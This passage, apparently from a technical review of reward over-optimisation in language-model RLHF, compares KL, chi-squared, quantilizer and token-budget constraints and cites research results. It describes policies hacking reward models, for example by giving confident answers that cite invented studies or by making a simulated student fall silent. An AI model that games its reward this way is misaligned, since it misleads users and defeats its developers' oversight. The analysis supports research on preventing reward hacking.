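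Another of Ramamurthy and colleagues' experiments resembles the proxy and gold design. They trained weaker classifiers on part of the labelled data, used them as rewards with the KL penalty, and scored the results with the classifier trained on all the data. With 2,000 labels, NLPO scored 0.599 and PPO 0.598. With 10,000, NLPO scored 0.617 and PPO 0.593. If NLPO's mask protected the policy from the classifier's errors, its advantage should have been largest with the weakest classifier, but it had no advantage there. The masked policy's text was still more fluent, with a perplexity of 33.5 against 35.9.

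The telecoms results are harder to interpret. On questions about data networks, every trained model scored below the initial one, and the mask recovered less than half a point with either algorithm. The policy may have learned to get higher scores from the judge without becoming more accurate. But the published examples show free-form questions in training and multiple-choice or true-or-false questions in the test, so the change of format could also explain the lower scores. The drops could also be chance. Nearly all the telecoms scores are whole multiples of 1/230, which suggests tests of about 230 questions, too few to rule out chance even for the largest drop, from 55.7% to 50.9%.

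## What each constraint guarantees about whole responses

Masks and token penalties act on one position at a time, but a reward model scores the whole response. Over-optimisation is harmful when training makes the model often produce responses that the reward model badly overrates. How often a constraint allows such responses depends on how its effects at each position add up over the whole text.

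### Three measures of one change

Suppose the reference writes a certain response once in a million attempts, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The KL divergence is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.08 \text{ nats}$$

At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.004 points of reward, so the change increases expected reward net of the penalty if the response scores half a point above the others. The KL divergence stays small because it weights this response's large log-ratio, 9.2, by a probability of only 1%.

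Two other measures of distance are far more sensitive. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average likelihood ratio over the policy's responses, minus one. It is about 100 here, because 1% of the responses have a ratio of 10,000. The other measure is the largest likelihood ratio, which is 10,000 here.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens when rare responses can have enormous scores. Their condition is that the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed, meaning that for every positive t

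$$\lim_{s\to\infty} e^{ts}\,P(\text{score}>s)=\infty$$

If high scores become rare more slowly than any exponential, then for any target score and any KL limit, however small, some policy provably exceeds the target on average while staying within the limit.

The proof raises the probability of all scores above a threshold s to c/s. Those responses then add at least about c to the average score, whatever the threshold. Suppose a score above s has probability 1/s² under the reference, and c is 10:

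| Threshold s | Reference probability | Policy probability | KL divergence | χ² | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 nats | 100 | 1 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in a million | 0.00002 nats | 100 | 100 million |

The average score rises by about 10 or more in every row, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the scores instead had a light tail, with probability e^(−s) of exceeding s, a policy would need a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats to raise the average score by 10.

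If the extreme scores come from errors and true quality is light-tailed, almost none of this gain reflects better quality, because a policy with nearly zero KL divergence from the reference has nearly the same average quality as the reference. The formula for the optimal policy also does not define a valid policy, because its normalising sum Z is infinite at every β.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, both the reward and the KL divergence would more likely keep growing, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about a cap on KL divergence, or a controller that steers it towards a target. Once the average score is very large, a policy at its cap can hack the reward more extremely by giving up quality, which lowers its reward only a little.

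With light-tailed errors, the result depends on whether the errors are independent of quality. If they are, exp(r/β) splits into one factor for quality and one for error, so the optimal policy favours better responses however large the errors are. If quality has no upper bound, it rises without limit as β falls towards zero.

Without independence, this can fail even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, quality has a standard normal distribution, but only responses within one standard deviation of the average have errors. The highest scores then come from mediocre responses with large errors, so quality stops improving. The paper gives the limiting quality as 0, although selection should still favour the better responses in that group and push the limit towards 1.

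### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens with two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat had written. Pythia's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal, which implies light tails. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

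Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token strings that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and raise its average score by only about 0.02 points. Under a KL penalty, this kind of gibberish therefore adds little reward for the divergence it requires.

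The measurements cover only two fairly small reward models, and the search could have missed higher-scoring strings. They also measure total scores rather than errors, although light-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors unlikely. Strictly, no reward model limited to texts of a fixed maximum length can have a heavy tail, because its scores have a maximum. The practical question is whether that maximum is high enough to outweigh the rarity of the text.

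If the tails are light, something else must explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, since the features that earn a response an undeserved high score may also make it worse. Clipping the reward would remove heavy tails but not this dependence. Clipping can also create a new error when extreme outcomes matter, as they do for a trading agent whose actual profits and losses are heavy-tailed.

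### A bound from chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a condition that developers can check on ordinary responses, which is that the proxy and gold rewards have a positive correlation κ under the reference policy. Write G̃ and G for the policy's gains in average proxy and gold reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference. Then

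$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The standardised proxy reward is the sum of κ times the gold reward and a remainder whose variance under the reference is 1 − κ². Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1−κ²)χ²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Any further gain in proxy reward must come from an increase in gold reward.

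With κ = 0.8, a policy that gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward at χ² = 1 must gain at least 0.375 standard deviations of gold reward. At χ² = 100, as in the rare-response example, the bound guarantees a gold gain only if the proxy gain exceeds 6 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy improves on the reference. Developers can still use it to avoid reward hacking by keeping the reference if no policy makes the right-hand side positive.

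A penalty of λχ² also changes the optimal policy. Its likelihood ratio grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{r(x,y)-\nu}{2\lambda}\right)$$

where ν makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table applies this formula to two earlier cases, a one-in-a-million response that the reward model overrates by 2 points and a genuinely better answer that starts at 1% and scores one point higher.

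| λ | Probability of the overrated response | Probability of the improved answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 51% |
| 0.005 | 0.02% | 100% |

No value of β separated the error from the improvement as well as the support constraint did. At β = 0.2, the best compromise, the KL penalty gave the error a probability of 2.2% and the improvement 60%. The support constraint's advantage depends on the error starting out much rarer than the improvement. If both started at 1%, λ = 0.005 would allow both.

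Long responses make χ² harder to use. If each token contributes an independent χ² of 0.01, a 500-token response has a total KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, but its χ² is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 144. χ² is also hard to estimate from samples. In the rare-response example, 100 draws from the policy have a 37% chance of missing the rare response, which would make the estimate about zero instead of 100.

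### Distance over visited states

Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem measures χ² over both the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy saves money by giving only slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

They compared penalties in five environments, with five runs per setting. The language-model experiment used a large reward model as the gold reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median gold reward at each penalty's best coefficient. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

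| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
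| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Most of the improvement in the glucose and pandemic simulations came from including visited states in the penalty. When the penalty covered only actions, χ² beat KL in two environments and lost in three. With the language model, χ² led by 0.13, which is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, though the χ² runs varied less. Choosing the best coefficient also required the gold reward.

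For a chatbot that writes one answer, the two kinds of distance are the same, because the tokens determine every later state. With tools, later states also depend on the environment's replies, and a small change in commands can lead to very different files or web pages. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expect visited states to matter more as language models work over many turns. They estimate the distance with a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's states from the reference's, so the theorem holds only approximately in practice.

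Other theoretical work favours χ². *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves guarantees for RLHF with a χ² penalty, and *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites a mixed χ² penalty as a stronger safeguard against over-optimisation than KL.

### A cap on the likelihood ratio

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter rule in 2015. Her q-quantilizer ranks the reference's possible actions by proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the guarantee, which for any cost C that is never negative is

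$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[C]$$

The bound holds because a q-quantilizer makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference. A 0.1-quantilizer can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to at most one in 100,000, however high its score. The bound requires only a finite average cost under the reference, whereas the χ² bound requires a finite variance and a KL bound requires light tails.

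In the five-token example, the top 10% by score is all of E's 1% and most of C's 10%. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore writes E 10% of the time and C 90%, for an average true worth of 0.35, whereas no KL penalty beat the reference's 0.09. But the result depends on q, since a 0.01-quantilizer would always write E. It also depends on which token is overrated. If it were C, a 0.1-quantilizer would always write C.

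Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. Without one, the proxy's average error under the reference distribution can be small because badly underrated actions offset badly overrated ones. Selecting the actions the proxy ranks highest then keeps the overrated actions and discards the underrated ones.

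Carey tested approximate quantilizers on a driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three tasks, they beat agents that maximised the proxy. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than imitating the demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theory's guarantee applied, so the experiments support quantilization less clearly than the theorem does.

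Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives its density as nu^(n−1), where u is a response's rank by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most n. At n = 10 the cap equals a 0.1-quantilizer's, but Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000, where the cap allows a one-in-a-million response to appear up to 6% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward model is accurate only on typical samples, and proposes lowering the scores of atypical ones.

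The cap has to apply to complete responses. If a system quantilizes every token with q = 0.5, each token's probability at most doubles, but the probability of a 100-token response can grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, under the assumption that costs are independent.

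### A hundred permitted tokens

A nucleus rule has the same difficulty with long responses, and it doesn't limit how much the policy can raise the probability of even a single token inside the nucleus. Token C in the five-token example has a reference probability of 0.1 and lies inside the nucleus at p = 0.9. If a response consists of 100 such tokens, its probability under the reference is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A policy that always writes this response has a KL divergence of 230 nats from the reference, but its nucleus penalty is zero.

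A tiny probability doesn't by itself make a response strange. With the five-token distribution at every position, even a typical 100-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. A response with C at all 100 positions is strange because the reference would normally choose C about ten times. The rule permits three tokens at each position, so it allows 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, complete responses and treats them all alike, though almost none of them were in the reward model's training data.

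BSPO's much lower threshold admits still more combinations, and Dai and colleagues' proxy misjudged about a quarter of the pairs even without unsupported tokens.

A policy can also hack the reward with fluent text that incurs only a small KL penalty. Suppose a user asks whether a supplement improves sleep, and the reference model opens with "The" 60% of the time, "It" 25% and "Yes" 10%. After "Yes", it tends to write a confident answer that cites a study, sometimes an invented one. If the reward model overrates confidence, a policy can earn a high score by always starting with "Yes" and then writing as the reference would. Every token can pass the nucleus test, and also BSPO's test if the comparison data contain similar answers.

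The KL penalty does little better here. The first word adds 2.3 nats and the rest add nothing, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.12 points of reward. A summed KL penalty deters the 100-token sequence because each choice goes against the reference, but it barely deters a bad answer that the reference would continue itself after the first word.

### Paying once to switch

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) use this weakness to argue generally against relying on a KL constraint. The reference is usually a model trained to predict what certain people would write, and developers trust those people to avoid certain bad outcomes. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out actions those people would never take, so it gives those actions some probability. Reinforcement learning can then find them and make them common.

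Small KL divergences don't prevent a policy from taking harmful actions that the trusted people never take. Suppose the reference gives one such action a 1% chance. The people's divergence from the reference is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the reference has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. We can add to any such program an instruction to pursue high reward after some event that has never happened. Since the event is new, both versions fit the past data equally well. If the addition takes 20 bits, the altered version has about a millionth of the original's weight. A policy can therefore adopt the new behaviour with a total KL divergence from the predictor of about 14 nats, no matter how long the behaviour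 continues.

The addition is shorter when the objective, the event and the level of reward sought are simpler to describe. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple unprecedented events, which it does extremely slowly. The conclusion matters most if near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous, as Cohen and colleagues assume.

In a practical test, researchers used the base version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B as both the reference policy and a simulated student. The policy being trained played a teacher, and another model rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A fixed penalty per token either failed to restrain the policy or kept it from learning, so the researchers built a network that enforced a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

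With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies earned a neutral score of 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. The policy used most of its KL budget in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the policy only partly established this pattern. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat policy's in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat policy's in 88.7%.

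With the same total KL budget, longer conversations had the same share of empty replies as shorter ones at 10 nats and a larger share at 20, even though their KL divergence per token was lower. This is good evidence that a per-token average can fail to reveal a lasting change. It is weaker evidence for the full theorem, because the experiment doesn't show that near-optimal policies are generally simple, and Mixtral is far from the idealised predictor.

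A nucleus rule might have blocked the first silent turn if Mixtral gave it a low enough probability. After a few silent turns, however, silence would be inside the nucleus, so the rule would not stop a policy that could begin the pattern with permitted tokens.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead. Their pessimistic imitator uses several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action 5%, 2% and 0%, it gets 0%. These lowest probabilities can add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. With high probability, a system that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently for language models, and if the models of the trusted people disagreed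 too much, the system would constantly ask for help.

### A budget over the prefix

An apparent repair for token rules is to keep a running total and tighten the limit as a response uses it up. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called CPPO. At each token they measure D, half the summed absolute difference between the next-token probabilities of the current policy and those of the version that generated the response. The mask drops an update that would move the token's probability further away if D, multiplied by a position weight w, exceeds

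$$\min\{\delta,\;\delta+\delta_b W-S\}$$

S is the sum of wD over earlier tokens, and W is the sum of their weights. The weight falls from 1 at the start to 0.8 at the end, so the limit is stricter for early tokens, which affect more of the text.

In one experiment δ was 0.15 and δ_b was 0.015. Suppose the first three tokens each have D = 0.08 and weights close to 1. The limits are 0.15, 0.085 and 0.02, so the mask allows the first two updates and blocks the third. A rule that tested each token separately against 0.15 would allow all three.

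Across four Qwen3 models, CPPO's average score on competition mathematics was 1.9 to 5.6 percentage points higher than that of DPPO, which tests each token separately. The prefix budget and the position weights each helped on their own, and shuffling the weights among positions reduced the gain. Each run's score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, so the scores are probably somewhat high for every method.

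These results support cumulative limits on update size, but they don't test whether such limits protect against a faulty reward model, because a program checked the answers instead of a reward model. The budget also limits only the size of each update, so it doesn't keep the policy near a fixed reference. Even within one update, the total allowance grows with response length, from about 1.5 for 100 tokens to about 108 for 8,000 tokens. For base models, Mao and colleagues also raised δ_b by up to a factor of two for responses with larger divergences.

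A fixed total budget against a frozen reference could provide the missing guarantee. If the policy must keep the sum of log-likelihood ratios at or below B nats on every response it can write, not just on average, then no response can become more than e^B times as likely as under the reference. This is the quantilizer's cap with q = e^(−B). With a 10-nat budget, a policy that always chose C could do so with certainty for only four tokens.

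But a budget of 10 nats still allows a ratio of about 22,000, enough to raise a response's probability from one in a million to about 2%. A smaller budget restricts long responses, where harmless changes of style can add up to several nats. Letting the budget grow with length solves that problem but removes the fixed cap on the ratio.

Developers could instead limit how improbable a response is under the reference, relative to typical text. With the five-token distribution, the 100-token sequence of C's is about 15 standard deviations less probable than a typical response, so even a loose limit would exclude it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a related rule that gives a bonus to responses whose likelihood under the reference falls between two bounds. Without the lower bound, the policy satisfied 43.0% of the constraints in its instructions,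 up from 22.2%, but response quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. Without the upper bound, responses became longer and more predictable, and quality fell to 3.51. Only the version with both bounds improved constraint satisfaction and quality together.

Neither kind of budget stops the confident answer about the supplement. Its text is ordinary for the reference, and its first word uses 2.3 nats, less than the 4.6 nats needed to let the policy always give the improved answer, whose probability starts at 1%.
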